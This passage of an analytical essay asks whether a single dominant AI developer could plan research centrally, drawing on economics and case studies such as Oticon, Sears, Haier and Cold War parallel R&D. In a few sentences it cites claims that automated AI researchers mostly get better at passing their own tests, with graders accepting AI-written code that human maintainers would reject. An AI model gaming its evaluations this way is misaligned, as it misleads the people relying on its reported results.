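Dwarkesh Patel's *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025) describes a company whose headquarters knows almost as much as it possibly could. Patel, an AI podcaster, imagines Google run by an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Copies of this AI replace all 30,000 middle managers, review every code change and answer every customer. A central "mega-Sundar" absorbs what the copies learn and sends out new ones with specialised training. Google might spend $100 billion a year on computing for mega-Sundar alone, much of it to simulate how markets and regulators would react to its plans. Patel gives only a 25% chance that such firms will work roughly this way.

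In the model, K would equal N, because headquarters could add a copy for every asset. Patel also assumes that the copies want what the company wants. If so, nobody needs to own anything to make an effort, local owners lose the one advantage that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give them, and headquarters should own everything. Patel's assumption is a large one, because developers cannot yet be sure of giving an AI exactly the goals they intend. If it holds, the case against central planning depends on things the model leaves out.

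The model has only one headquarters, which is the same whether the chain or the managers own the cafés. Managers cannot team up with each other or take their café to a different chain. The model can compare these two forms of ownership, but it does not include a newcomer who thinks that people would rather make good coffee at home.

This omission matters a great deal for AI research. Suppose ten teams are improving one design for training models, and headquarters has perfect access to their records. The records show steady progress, and coordination speeds it up. If the design turns out to be a dead end, headquarters will have been wrong despite knowing everything its teams knew. A competitor with a different theory would have run different experiments. Headquarters could not have collected those results from its own teams, however good its AI, because without the competitor nobody would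 have produced them.

Computer simulations can have the same gap. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) compares a planner with two kinds of market in artificial economies with 150 sectors. The planner's average loss, a score that combines problems such as unmet demand and poor quality, was 0.10 in the main runs, against 0.31 for an ordinary market and 0.27 for one with more arbitrage and hedging. But the planner, unlike the firms, used a table of which sectors supply which. In a representative run, 41% of sectors had no firms. The model included innovation only as a penalty, so neither the planner nor the firms could invent a product. Fernández Salguero points out all of these flaws and does not claim that the result shows planning to be better.

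### Data that nobody has produced yet

Peter Boettke and Rosolino Candela, two economists in the tradition of Mises and Hayek, think that no amount of computing can close this gap. In *On the feasibility of technosocialism* (2023), they extend Hayek's argument about discovery to AI, and say that the knowledge a planner needs comes into existence only as people trade what they own. In a passage reproduced by Conversable Economist, they write that "if you assume away change, you assume away the possibility of economic growth". Boettke and Giguère restate the argument in *Markets and Machines* (2026), using lithium as an example. Its price rises because buyers compete for it, so a computer cannot look up the price before they have competed.

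Whether AI lets headquarters know enough to plan depends on what kind of knowledge headquarters lacks. Some of it is the scattered knowledge that Hayek described in 1945. AI can collect a great deal of that, so Dapprich and Greenwood's *Cybersocialism and the Socialist Calculation Debate* is partly right that advances in computing make planning more feasible. Other knowledge does not exist until somebody acts. For example, nobody knows whether a new training method works at full scale until someone has tried it.

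Boettke and Candela go too far if they mean that only trade can produce this second kind of knowledge. A laboratory can find out whether the method works by training the model, without any property changing hands. Trade adds evidence of how much other people want the result and what they would give up for it. Headquarters can learn how to halve the cost of a model by experiment alone, but it has to offer people something to buy to learn whether they would prefer a cheaper model or a more careful one.

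Boettke and colleagues also argue that many companies with AI will always use more knowledge than a single planner with equally good AI. Scientists and entrepreneurs often recognise a promising problem before they can explain why it is promising, much as people can swim without being able to describe how. When a planner takes over decisions from many companies, fewer people are in a position to notice such problems.

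A dominant developer could answer that it has much better AI than anyone else. It could also run a million copies, each looking for opportunities, so the number of minds searching need not fall. The argument about numbers is therefore weaker against a dominant AI developer than against a ministry full of officials, but it still applies if the copies think alike and notice the same things.

### Whether only entrepreneurs can set new goals

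In *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, Emanuele Martinelli, a philosopher at the University of Zurich, argues that planning would fail however good the technology became. He sorts agents by what they can do. A speed camera only responds to cars. A chess program chooses its moves, but someone else gave it the goal of winning. Human beings can choose new goals, and in a market entrepreneurs do this for a living. Someone who decides to import copper now has to care about ship traffic in the Suez Canal, which no planner could have known to include in that person's data. Martinelli puts governments, company managers and AI systems in the same class as the chess program, and concludes that an economy run by them would lack the agents that create innovation.

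The copper example does not support such a sharp distinction. Martinelli's importer has the general aim of making a profit and chooses copper as a way to do it. An AI agent that was told to raise profits and decided to buy copper would be doing much the same thing. Martinelli sets aside artificial general intelligence in a footnote, arguing that it is reasonable to assume nobody can build it because the human mind is too complex to model. The rest of the argument depends heavily on that assumption, which few AI developers would accept.

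Another footnote considers whether a dictator who personally makes every decision might count as an agent who sets new goals. Martinelli replies with Hayek's objection that one mind could never gather enough information to run an economy, but AI weakens that objection.

A narrower version of the argument is more convincing. In the planned economies Martinelli describes, the planner fixes the objective and an algorithm ranks every proposal by how well it serves that objective. A proposal to pursue something else gets a low score, however good it is. A dominant developer that measured all its teams by progress on one model would likewise give a low score to a team that wanted to build something different. An AI could invent a new goal, but its proposal would still score poorly if it were judged by the old one.

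### A fast planner and a slow test

Even a headquarters that plans well needs a way to find out when it is wrong. Gwern Branwen's essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes companies as systems with two levels. At the inner level, managers plan quickly and in detail, using any method they like, but their measures of success may be misleading. At the outer level, a company in a market faces the test of profit or bankruptcy, which eventually exposes mistakes the planners miss.

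Gwern's clearest example is a 2018 experiment in which AI agents learned to play capture the flag in a video game. Each agent learned from the points it earned during a match. Points come often, so they are good for learning, but an agent can collect many of them and still lose. The training procedure therefore used wins to compare the 30 agents in the population, and after each set of matches it replaced weak agents with altered copies of better ones. Wins gave little information about which moves had been good, but selecting for them kept the agents from chasing points at the expense of winning.

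Bankruptcy is an even cruder signal. It is a single yes-or-no result after billions of decisions, and nobody can tell from it whether the company failed because of its accountant, its research or bad luck. It improves decisions only across many companies, because good decisions become more common among those that survive. Companies also cannot copy themselves accurately, so Gwern expects the improvement from one generation to the next to be small. Patel accepts this account and thinks AI firms would improve faster because they could copy themselves, but he still expects markets to test them from outside.

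If a dominant developer survives, its good and bad decisions survive together, and there are no failed competitors whose mistakes could help show which were which. The developer could run many competing teams of AI agents, as in the video game. But in the game, rules the agents could not change determined who won, whereas headquarters would set the rules for its own teams.

An outer test is also of little use if the planner can switch it off. Gwern recounts an attempt to make gloves and socks that would warn people who cannot feel pain, such as leprosy patients, about heat and pressure. The patients ignored the warnings when stopping was inconvenient. When researchers added electric shocks, some patients turned the system off before doing something dangerous and turned it back on afterward. A headquarters that designs its own safety tests could similarly ignore or disable them when they are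 inconvenient, especially near a deadline.

### Which tests survive without rivals

Some outer tests do not depend on competition. Computer-checked proofs are the clearest case, and outsiders can repeat the check if the developer publishes them. Physical experiments are nearly as robust, because whether a drug shrinks a tumour or a chip overheats does not depend on what its designers hoped. But headquarters still chooses which experiments to run and when to stop, so it can avoid unwelcome results.

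Many goals of AI research have no test of this sort. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that a laboratory full of automated researchers, cut off from customers, would mostly get better at its own tests. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. In one comparison Reed cites, human maintainers of software projects would have rejected almost half of the AI-written changes that automatic graders had accepted. Reed argues that better simulations would not solve this, because the missing data are other people's reactions to the product, which do not exist until they encounter it. Coding is a partial exception, because an AI developer uses its own coding tools every day and soon notices when they fail.

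Reed's argument counts against isolation more than against monopoly. A dominant developer that sells to millions of people would get plenty of reactions, including complaints and cancelled subscriptions. Customers provide a real external test because they can refuse to buy, and Mises's planners lacked such a test for the goods that factories use.

But a customer's decision whether to buy reveals less when no other company sells an alternative. Suppose a customer pays $60 a month for an assistant that is worth $100 a month to them. The developer has shelved a different design that would have been worth $150 to the same customer. If a competitor sold that design at the same price, the customer would switch. Without a competitor, the customer keeps paying for the existing assistant, and the developer's sales figures are the same as if the better design did not exist. The developer could find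 out which design the customer prefers by selling both, but it would first have to decide that the shelved one was worth finishing.

Profit becomes less informative in the same way. A hypothetical developer has $100 billion in annual sales and $60 billion in costs, $20 billion of which is waste. An efficient competitor could serve the same customers for $40 billion and charge them $50 billion. To keep those customers, the developer would have to match that price and lose $10 billion a year, which its managers would notice. Without a competitor, it makes a $40 billion profit and could waste another $40 billion a year before making a loss. The larger the profit margin, the larger a mistake has to be before it shows up as a loss. A state project funded by taxes would lack even this test.

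A dominant developer would be so far from bankruptcy that the risk would hardly affect its decisions. Its owners would also lose a check they rely on, because they would have no competitors to compare it with. Patel worries that the shareholders of an automated firm would know almost nothing compared with an AI chief executive that knew everything. Shareholders in one of several AI companies can at least see when a competitor has achieved more with the same money, but the owners of a dominant developer would have only its own account of what had been possible.

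## Internal markets in companies and the owner's power to intervene

A headquarters that cannot tell which ideas will work might let its teams decide instead of planning in detail. It could give each team a budget and a share of what it earns, let teams buy from one another, and intervene only when it sees something they have missed. This is an internal market, in which units of one organisation buy, sell or bid for resources among themselves. It seems to offer a dominant developer both the initiative of a market and the coordination of a single owner. Several companies have tried internal markets, and one of the hardest parts was deciding when the owner should leave the units alone and convincing them that it would.

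### Why owners struggle to promise restraint

The American economist Oliver Williamson asked in a 1985 book why a large firm cannot do everything that many small firms do, and more. Suppose ten small companies earn $100 million between them. If a large firm buys them all and lets each carry on exactly as before, which Williamson called replication, it also earns $100 million. Its headquarters then intervenes only where this will raise the total, for example by having two units share a warehouse. Williamson called this selective intervention. If both steps work, the large firm never does worse than the small ones and sometimes does better. The same reasoning would favour merging it with the next large firm, and so on until one company ran the whole economy.

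In his Nobel lecture, Williamson (2018) looks for the flaw by imagining a manufacturer that buys its supplier. The arrangement depends on four promises.

1. The manufacturer will let the supplier keep what it earns, after deductions for overheads, maintenance and wear on the equipment.
2. The supplier's managers will take good care of the equipment, although they no longer own it.
3. The manufacturer will overrule them only when it expects a net gain.
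4. The manufacturer will report those gains honestly and share them as agreed.

Neither the manufacturer nor the managers of its new unit can be held to their promises. The manufacturer runs the accounts, so it can raise the unit's overhead charges or lower the price it pays the unit. It can also claim that an emergency justified an order when it mainly wanted to shift income to itself. The managers can neglect maintenance, which is hard to prove and may go unnoticed for a while. Two separate companies could take such a dispute to court, but courts refuse to hear one division's complaint against another, which makes a hierarchy, in Williamson's words, "its own court of ultimate appeal".

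These doubts can change how a team behaves before anyone breaks a promise. Suppose a dominant AI developer offers a team a quarter of any money it saves, to spend on its own research. The team thinks it can save $40 million on running a model, which would earn it $10 million. But it sees an even chance that headquarters will charge $30 million of new overheads against the saving, which would cut the reward to $2.5 million. The expected reward is then $6.25 million. If the team values the time it would need at $8 million, it won't start, and the company misses out on the $40 million saving. The team may do better by lobbying the people who set the overheads.

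Nicolai Foss, a management scholar, thinks Williamson went too far in calling selective intervention impossible. Foss (2001) points out in *Selective Intervention and Internal Hybrids* that if it were impossible, companies would hardly ever delegate, yet they delegate all the time. Promises are also broken in markets, and Foss (2006) adds in *Is Selective Intervention Really "Impossible"?* that where courts are weak, companies may keep their promises better than independent traders do.

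Reputation is one reason delegation can work. Foss draws here on a theory by the economists Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, who describe the decision rights of subordinates as "loaned, not owned". In a simple version, headquarters promises to fund whatever a team proposes. The team searches harder for ideas because it trusts this promise, and its extra effort is worth B a year to headquarters. One day the team proposes a project that headquarters knows will lose L. A veto would save L but end the trust for good. If headquarters values a dollar next year at δ dollars today, it gains by keeping its promise when

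L < δB/(1 − δ)

With B at $2 million and δ at 0.8, the limit is $8 million. Headquarters would accept a $5 million mistake to preserve the team's trust but would veto a $50 million one. A promise of independence is therefore more believable for small experiments than for the largest training runs, where an untested design may most need a sponsor who disagrees with headquarters.

B also depends on what people can do once they stop trusting their managers. Researchers with offers from rival developers can leave, which makes a broken promise expensive. Researchers at a dominant developer would have fewer places to go. If that halved B, the limit would fall to $4 million, and headquarters could profitably break its word more often. B would not fall to zero, because resentful researchers who stay can still do damage.

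### Oticon's market in projects

The Danish hearing-aid maker Oticon tried to organise itself like a market and then retreated (Foss 2001). It led its industry with 15% of the market in 1979, but had only 7% by the end of 1987. Its engineers were good at miniaturising hearing aids that sit behind the ear, and its managers expected models worn inside the ear to fail commercially. Oticon had started projects on in-the-ear models as early as 1979 but shelved them. In 1987 the American company Starkey introduced a hearing aid far more sophisticated than anything Oticon sold.

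Lars Kolind became chief executive of Oticon in 1988. He cut costs first, approving even trivial expenses himself, and in August 1991 he abolished the departments at headquarters. Under what he called the spaghetti organisation, any employee could propose a project. A committee of Kolind and three other managers approved projects that fitted Oticon's business and were expected to earn a positive return within three years at a discount rate of 30%. At that rate, a project that costs 1 million kroner and pays out only at the end of the third year has to return about 2.2 million.

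Project leaders at Oticon advertised for staff on an electronic noticeboard and negotiated pay with them. Employees chose which projects to join, and at first Kolind required them to hold at least three jobs. Oticon had no internal prices, so this was a market for people and projects more than for goods. Staff could also buy shares in the company, and Kolind invested 25 million kroner of his own money.

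As a result, Oticon quickly revived the shelved in-the-ear projects and halved its development time. By 1993, half of its sales came from products it had introduced since 1991. These years come from the company accounts that Foss gives for the period.

| Year | Revenue (million kroner) | Profit margin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1988 | 423.8 | 1.6% |
| 1991 | 476.5 | 1.8% |
| 1994 | 750.3 | 17.9% |
| 1996 | 1,087.3 | 12.8% |
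| 1999 | 1,884.3 | 17.9% |

The new organisation probably deserves only part of the credit. MultiFocus, the automatic hearing aid that Oticon employees later said had saved the company, appeared in 1991, so much of the work on it must have preceded the reorganisation. But the project market did let employees finish good ideas their old managers had dropped, a second chance that people usually expect rivals to provide.

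The arrangement also had problems. Oticon ran about 70 projects at a time, and the committee kept records of only the 10 to 20 largest. Employees signed up for more work than they had hours for, and project leaders poached one another's staff. Some teams held back knowledge because they saw other projects as competitors for resources. Teams also lobbied the committee for high priority, which made recruiting easier.

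Foss thinks that better project management could have fixed most of this, and that the committee's interventions did more harm. The committee could stop a project or change its staff at any time, and often did. Sometimes it had good reasons, such as a new technology that made the work pointless. Kolind believed that he and the committee often knew more about a project's prospects than the team did. Even if he was right every time, he may still have done damage, because employees learned that approval meant little. At a 1995 meeting announced as "Take shots at top management!", they complained that Oticon was much better at starting projects than at finishing them.

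From 1996 Oticon moved to a matrix organisation, in which projects sit within larger business teams and answer to several managers. Senior managers proposed most projects and appointed their leaders. They examined ideas more carefully before approving them and made it a policy to finish what they had approved. The more hierarchical company therefore interfered less with projects once they were running. Foss suggests three reasons. Staff in a hierarchy have firm expectations about which decisions belong to each post, and a chief executive who takes one away violates them. A chief executive at the top of several layers also knows less about each project and so is less tempted to meddle, and anyone who does meddle risks overruling all the managers in between.

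He also suggests that managers who want to keep a promise of independence can choose not to learn too much about their teams' work. This would be difficult for a dominant developer whose AI read every experiment log. Its teams would know that headquarters could see each setback on the day it happened, and they might avoid experiments that look bad for months before they work. Headquarters could restrict its access to the logs, but it could lift the restriction whenever it became worried.

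Oticon's history fits Williamson's theory, but it also fits other explanations. Kolind had become busy with subsidiaries that Oticon had acquired, and the spaghetti organisation may have depended on his personal skills. Foss had no similar company to compare with Oticon, and he deliberately pursued one economic interpretation. Few employees from 1991 were still at the company, so he relied mainly on earlier books, articles and reports by academics, journalists and insiders, though he also interviewed Kolind and the head of personnel in June 2000. The abstract of the published version of *Selective Intervention and Internal Hybrids* rightly says only that managerial meddling "arguably caused" the change.

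Foss also considers whether a disorderly arrangement might be useful for only a few years. On this explanation, the project market shook up a bureaucratic company, and the matrix then let it profit from the inventions. Revenue kept growing after 1996, but by 2001 Oticon had not produced anything as radical as DigiFocus, the fully digital hearing aid it launched in 1996. If this explanation is right, the retreat was not a failure, and a dominant developer might want to alternate between looser and tighter organisation.

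### Sears and the cost of staying out

The American retailer Sears went further than Oticon by having its units pay one another. Eddie Lampert, a hedge fund manager, had merged Sears with the discount chain Kmart in 2005. In January 2008 he divided the company into more than 30 units, including clothing, tools, IT and the appliance brand Kenmore. Each had its own president, board of directors and profit-and-loss statement, and Lampert tied executives' bonuses to operating profit. Once a year each president asked him for money. A unit that wanted IT help had to sign a formal agreement with the IT unit or hire an outside contractor. Lampert expected that leaders acting selfishly would run their units rationally and produce better information for him.

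For *Sun Tzu at Sears*, Kimes (2013) interviewed more than 40 former executives about what happened next. The appliances unit had to pay fees to the Kenmore unit, so it earned more from brands such as LG and gave them better places in the stores. The tool brand Craftsman considered selling a tool with a battery from DieHard, another Sears brand, but dropped the idea to avoid paying royalties. Sears did not dispute either story. Former executives also said the clothing unit cut its sales staff because it knew people from other departments would help its customers.

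Units fought over space in the weekly advertising circular until Lampert's committee made them bid for it. The arguments eased, but richer units could buy more space. In 2011 the sporting-goods unit bought part of the Mother's Day cover to advertise a minibike popular with young boys. Its bid reflected what the space was worth to sporting goods, but not the effect on every other unit if shoppers looking for a Mother's Day present ignored the circular.

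In 2010 some executives wanted to test lower prices at several dozen Kmart stores, bringing them within 5% of Walmart's. The unit presidents liked the idea, but none would contribute to the $2 million cost, which would have reduced their own profits. Suppose the test would have earned an extra $6 million, spread evenly over 30 units, or $200,000 each. No unit would have had a reason to pay for the test alone, although together they would have come out $4 million ahead. This was an obvious occasion for headquarters to intervene, but when the executives asked the chief executive for a loan, he refused.

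Nobody knows whether the test would have succeeded, but the episode shows that selective intervention can fail because the owner intervenes too little as well as too much. Oticon's managers overruled projects that employees thought they controlled, while Sears held back when its units could not agree to pay for something that might have helped them all. An owner who has promised to stay out may find it hard to recognise when the units want help.

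Writers disagree about how much the internal market contributed to Sears's collapse. In *Failing to Plan*, Rozworski and Phillips (2019), who want to show that large-scale planning works, treat the internal market as the main cause and describe Sears before the takeover as stagnating "but by no means troubled". The company's longer history makes that description hard to accept. According to Colvin and Wahba (2019), in *Sears' seven decades of self-destruction*, Sears's inflation-adjusted market value peaked in May 1965. In 1981 its retail business had a return on sales 36% below the industry median, and Walmart passed it in early 1991. The merged company's profits fell by 45% in 2007, before Lampert created the units.

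Lampert made other decisions that would have hurt a company with any structure. In 2012 Sears spent less than 1% of its revenue on capital investment, compared with 2.8% at Walmart, because he thought the money was better spent elsewhere, especially on the online business. Fortune later reported an estimate that Sears's online sales halved between 2013 and 2017. Axios' *Sears was retail's cutting edge for a century, until it wasn't* (2017) also blames heavy spending on share buybacks. Sales fell from $49.1 billion to $39.9 billion between the takeover and Kimes's article, but no study separates the effects of the internal market, the lack of investment and the wider problems of similar shops.

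Kimes's interviews are better evidence about specific decisions than about Sears's collapse. Many interviewees had left unhappily, but their accounts of Kenmore and the price test describe a clear mechanism that would also operate at a healthy company. A discount in one part of a department store brings customers to the others, so retailers usually make departments accept sacrifices for one another. Lampert had instead compared Sears to a shopping street where every shop runs itself. The teams behind a flagship AI model are more like departments than separate shops. If the team that cleans training data earned its budget from internal customers, it might neglect an improvement that would make every later experiment slightly better, because no single team would pay for it.

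### An internal market that lasted

Haier, a Chinese maker of household appliances, has kept an internal market much longer. It introduced its present approach in 2005, linking employees' rewards to the customers they serve, and later divided itself into several thousand small enterprises. These enterprises negotiate contracts with one another and can often buy from outside suppliers if an internal one is worse. Haier became one of the world's largest appliance makers over the same period, so a manufacturer can survive internal contracting on this scale.

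It is much harder to say whether the internal market helped. Many of the best-known accounts are case studies based on interviews with Haier's managers, and they cannot show how the company would have done with an ordinary structure. Haier also benefited from a growing Chinese economy and bought established foreign businesses, including General Electric's appliance division in 2016.

Haier also has many external rivals. A unit that designs refrigerators has to compete with other companies' refrigerators, and an internal parts supplier has to stay reasonably close to outside prices. Managers can therefore tell a good internal contract from a bad one, as Klein's theory of the firm would predict. A dominant developer could copy Haier's small units and internal contracts, but a team unhappy with the company's system for training large models would have no comparable outside supplier.

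### Headquarters as an investor

A company can also let its units run themselves but make them compete for investment. Economists call this an internal capital market. Units propose projects, and headquarters decides which ones to fund. Because headquarters controls all the units, it can take money that one has raised and give it to another, which a bank cannot do with its borrowers. Stein (1997), in *Internal Capital Markets and the Competition for Corporate Resources*, calls this winner-picking and shows that it can create value even if the company raises no extra money.

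Suppose two AI projects could each borrow $1 billion on their own. Project A would turn its first billion into $1.5 billion and a second into $1.4 billion. Project B would turn its first into $1.1 billion and a second into $1 billion. As separate companies with a billion each, they would produce $2.6 billion. A headquarters that borrowed $2 billion and gave it all to A would produce $2.9 billion. If it mistakenly gave everything to B, it would produce only $2.1 billion.

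A correct choice gains $0.3 billion and a wrong one loses $0.5 billion, so putting all the money on one project pays only if headquarters is right more than 62.5% of the time. Stein's model suggests that internal capital markets may work better when headquarters oversees a small, focused set of projects. That favours a dominant AI developer, whose projects are easier to compare than a refinery and a clothing chain. But the more similar the projects are, the more likely headquarters is to misjudge all of them because of one mistaken belief.

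Brusco and Panunzi (2005) argue that winner-picking can also give managers less reason to make a profit, because headquarters may invest it in another unit. Similarly, an AI team would have less reason to cut its computing costs if the chips it saved went to the flagship model.

Other economists doubt that headquarters usually picks winners. Scharfstein and Stein's *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets* (2000) models a headquarters that gives too much capital to weak divisions. Division managers can spend their time on productive work or on improving their job prospects elsewhere, for example by giving speeches at conferences. They care about their division's output, but an hour away from productive work reduces it less in a weak division than in a strong one. Managers of weak divisions therefore spend more time on their job prospects and then demand more to stay.

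In the model, the chief executive does not own the company and can use spare cash for things she enjoys, such as travel. She therefore prefers to compensate managers with larger investment budgets rather than more cash. Managers like the larger budgets because they enjoy running bigger divisions, and the owners bear most of the cost.

The model also limits how far this can go. If a division manager gets a personal benefit of γ from each dollar of the division's output, and the chief executive gets φ, the last dollar invested in the strong division can produce at most 1 + γ/φ times as much as the last dollar invested in the weak one. If γ and φ are equal, it could produce up to twice as much. If the chief executive cared about output as much as a full owner would (φ = 1) and γ were 0.05, it would produce at most 5% more.

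On this account, a founder who owned much of a dominant developer would invest more sensibly than an official who ran a state project and had no stake in its output. The lack of external rivals would also weaken managers' bargaining position, since speaking at a conference helps them little if no comparable employer is hiring. But Scharfstein and Stein describe a second version in which managers make themselves hard to replace, for instance by keeping accounts that nobody else understands. This works without outside offers, and managers in a laboratory could do the same with badly documented code.

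### What the investment data show

If one division loses money and the company then invests less in a second, the internal capital market is not necessarily the cause, because both divisions may have worse prospects. Lamont (1997), in *Cash Flow and Investment*, avoided this problem by studying oil companies' non-oil businesses after the oil price fell in 1986. The companies cut investment in these units relative to the median in each unit's industry. The cuts fell mainly on units that the rest of the company had subsidised in 1985.

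*Internal Capital Markets and Investment* (Schnure, 1997) disputed this explanation. Most of the companies had plenty of cash, and few behaved as if a shortage was forcing them to cut. They may have had other reasons to invest less that year. Even if Lamont is right that the units' finances were linked, ending a subsidy to a weak unit could be a good decision. His result therefore does not show whether headquarters allocates money well.

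Scharfstein and Stein report that Shin and Stulz (1998) used data on the business segments of American companies and found that a segment's investment depended on the cash flow of unrelated segments. The help a segment received did not depend on whether it had the best opportunities in the company. Rajan, Servaes and Zingales (2000) found that diversified companies invested relatively more in weak industries, and relatively less in strong ones, than specialised companies did. The pattern was clearest in companies whose divisions had very different prospects.

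Scharfstein (1998) measured an industry's prospects by its Q, the market value of its companies divided by the cost of replacing their assets. A high Q suggests that investors expect new investment to be profitable. Specialised companies invested more when Q was higher, but investment by the divisions of conglomerates hardly responded to Q. The divisions' investment responded more when senior managers owned a larger part of the conglomerate, which fits the model's prediction about φ.

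Judith Chevalier objected in 1999 that a conglomerate's chemicals division may differ from an independent chemicals company in ways that the data don't record. Gertner, Powers and Scharfstein responded by following the same divisions before and after their parent companies spun them off. Scharfstein and Stein report that a division's investment was much less sensitive to Q before the spin-off. Following the same divisions gives a better comparison, although companies choose which divisions to spin off and when, and a division about to change its strategy may be more likely to be spun off.

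Researchers also compare a company's market value with what its divisions would be worth at the valuations of specialised competitors. If two divisions would be worth $60 billion and $40 billion, but the company's market value is $87 billion, it has a conglomerate discount of 13%. Many studies found such discounts, and Rajan and colleagues found the largest ones at companies with very different divisions and the most misdirected investment. Brusco and Panunzi note that economists agreed more widely that the discount existed than on its cause. Campa and Kedia challenged some of the evidence in 1999. Companies that diversify may have been doing badly beforehand, in which case their low value would be weak evidence of how headquarters divides the money.

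All these studies need outside companies for comparison. They estimate a division's prospects from the market value of specialised companies in its industry, or add up what a conglomerate's divisions would be worth on their own. The directors of a dominant AI developer could not do this for its most important projects, because no specialised company would be training models of the same kind. They might tend to support weak teams, as conglomerate managers do, and have no good way to measure that tendency.

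### When frequent intervention helps

Most of this research treats intervention as a drawback that managers should keep to a minimum. Foss's *More on Selective Intervention* describes an exception, from a later study he did with Phillip Nell, Torben Pedersen and Michael Glock of a large European financial services company. They surveyed 528 units at two points in time, covering 48 functions, such as IT and personnel, in 13 countries. Where the units of a function shared the impression that headquarters intervened often, they also did better at putting its strategy into practice.

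The researchers attribute this to people watching how headquarters treats other units as well as their own. If it intervenes often and openly, they see this as normal guidance and learn which goals it takes seriously. A rare intervention is harder to interpret and can look like distrust. If this is right, part of Oticon's trouble may have been that Kolind intervened while promising freedom, so employees saw each intervention as a breach of the rules.

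The study took place in one company and relied on surveys, so the results could reflect better managers in some functions, who both intervened more and ran things well. It also measured success by how well units implemented headquarters' strategy, which assumes headquarters already knows what it wants. The personnel department in one country rarely needs a different theory of how the company should hire. In research, there is no agreed answer to implement, and a team may be most valuable when it pursues something headquarters thinks is wrong. If headquarters has chosen a poor training method, units that implement its strategy well will all adopt that method.

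A dominant developer might therefore intervene openly and often in matters such as security, where it wants every team to follow the same rules, and leave exploratory research alone. But the two overlap when an exploratory team needs a large training run. Headquarters would have to approve the run on safety grounds, and if it refused, the team could not easily tell whether it thought the experiment was dangerous or doubted the idea.

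## Rival teams under one owner

When managers at headquarters cannot tell whether an unusual idea is good, they can postpone the decision by giving several teams the same problem, letting each try its own approach, and later dropping the ones that do badly. Most of the work will come to nothing, but economists who studied weapons development during the Cold War found that several attempts can still cost less than one.

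### Why several attempts can cost less than one

The RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force, wanted to know how many competing designs the Air Force should pay for. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, RAND economist Richard Nelson (1959) recommended parallel projects most clearly when the Air Force wanted a large technical advance, nobody knew which design was best, and prototypes were cheap compared with the whole system. Nelson illustrated the argument with a fighter aircraft in a 1961 article, and Scherer (2011) works through and extends that example in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*.

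Suppose a prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build and test. The test shows whether the design is good or poor. A good design, which has a probability of 0.4, needs another $50 million and 20 months. A poor one needs another $100 million and 50 months. If the Air Force builds one prototype and develops it whatever the result, the expected cost in millions of dollars is

10 + (0.4 × 50) + (0.6 × 100) = 90

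If it builds two, it has to develop a poor design only when both are poor, which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The expected cost is then

20 + (0.64 × 50) + (0.36 × 100) = 88

The second prototype costs $10 million but saves an average of $12 million later, and the aircraft is ready seven months sooner. The last column of the table adds $1 million for each month of waiting.

| Prototypes | Expected cost ($ million) | Expected months | Cost including delay ($ million) |
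| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | 90 | 58 | 148 |
| Two at once | 88 | 50.8 | 138.8 |
| Three at once | 90.8 | 46.5 | 137.3 |
| Four at once | 96.5 | 43.9 | 140.4 |
| Up to three, one after another | 80.4 | 65.7 | 146.1 |

At that cost of delay, building three prototypes at once is best. Scherer added the last row, in which the Air Force builds one prototype at a time and stops at the first good one. This plan is the cheapest and the slowest, and it would be the best of the five if a month of delay cost less than about half a million dollars. A dominant developer with no close rival may have less reason to hurry, and so less reason to run teams in parallel, unless the product is so valuable that any delay is expensive.

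The savings also depend on an early test that can distinguish good designs from poor ones. Without one, the Air Force would have to choose between its two prototypes at random, and building the second would only raise the expected cost to $100 million. In AI research, a small training run is a cheap prototype if it predicts how a method will perform at full scale. Otherwise, the developer has to pay for a full-scale run to find out, which makes each extra team very expensive.

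A single owner can run parallel projects on a large scale. Scherer describes how US officials in 1942 backed five ways of making material for an atomic bomb, each expected to cost about $100 million, and took four into production. The officials' ranking of the five changed several times between 1940 and 1943. In December 1941 they thought the centrifuge was one of the two best methods, but they cancelled its production plant eleven months later. If they had backed only their two favourites of 1941, one of the two would have failed.

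### Four teams and one mistaken belief

The fighter designs in the example succeed or fail independently, but teams under one owner often won't. If four teams each have a 0.3 chance of solving a problem and their results are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁴ = 0.76.

Now suppose all four rely on the same premise, such as a belief about what kind of data a model learns most from, and that this premise is right half the time. If it is right, each team succeeds with probability 0.6. If it is wrong, they all fail. Each team still has a 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 chance of success, so assessing the teams separately would reveal no difference. But the probability of at least one success falls to 0.5 × (1 − 0.4⁴) = 0.49, and adding more such teams could not raise it above 0.5.

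The owner can do better by dividing the teams between premises.

| What the four teams rely on | Chance of at least one success |
| --- | --- |
| All on the same premise | 0.49 |
| Two on each of two unrelated premises | 0.66 |
| Four independent approaches | 0.76 |
| Two on each of two premises, exactly one of which is right | 0.84 |

Planned diversity can therefore beat independence, because the owner can make sure at least one team works from the right premise. This can help even when the owner strongly favors one premise. Suppose the owner is 90% sure that premise X is right and thinks Y is right otherwise. The chance of success is 0.88 if all four teams work from X, and moving one team to Y raises it to 0.90. Keeping a team on Y improves the chance of success until the owner is about 94% sure of X.

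Nobody divides separate companies up like this, and they can also share a mistaken premise. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* points out that many possible approaches to a scientific problem are public knowledge. Researchers at different companies may therefore pick from the same short list. The leading AI developers all use versions of the transformer, a design for language models that Google researchers published in 2017. But any one of them could abandon it without asking the others.

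Scherer warns that an organisation running several projects may favour certain broad approaches, making the projects' results more alike. His simulation models research as throwing darts at a board with 100 prizes, each of which can be won only once. If 100 darts are thrown at random, about 36 hit a prize that another dart has already won. A single owner could aim its darts at different prizes, but only at those it knows about.

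Two teams are independent if they would fail for different reasons, and different names and managers do not ensure this. Teams that train models on the same data, use the same tests and learned their methods from the same people may fail together. Teams made of copies of one AI model would be an extreme case.

### Los Alamos and Livermore

The United States founded a second nuclear weapons laboratory partly so that its designers would not all think alike. The existing laboratory, Los Alamos in New Mexico, had designed the first atomic bombs. After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, the physicist Edward Teller and allies in the Air Force argued that Los Alamos was doing too little to develop a hydrogen bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge, was reluctant to pay for another laboratory.

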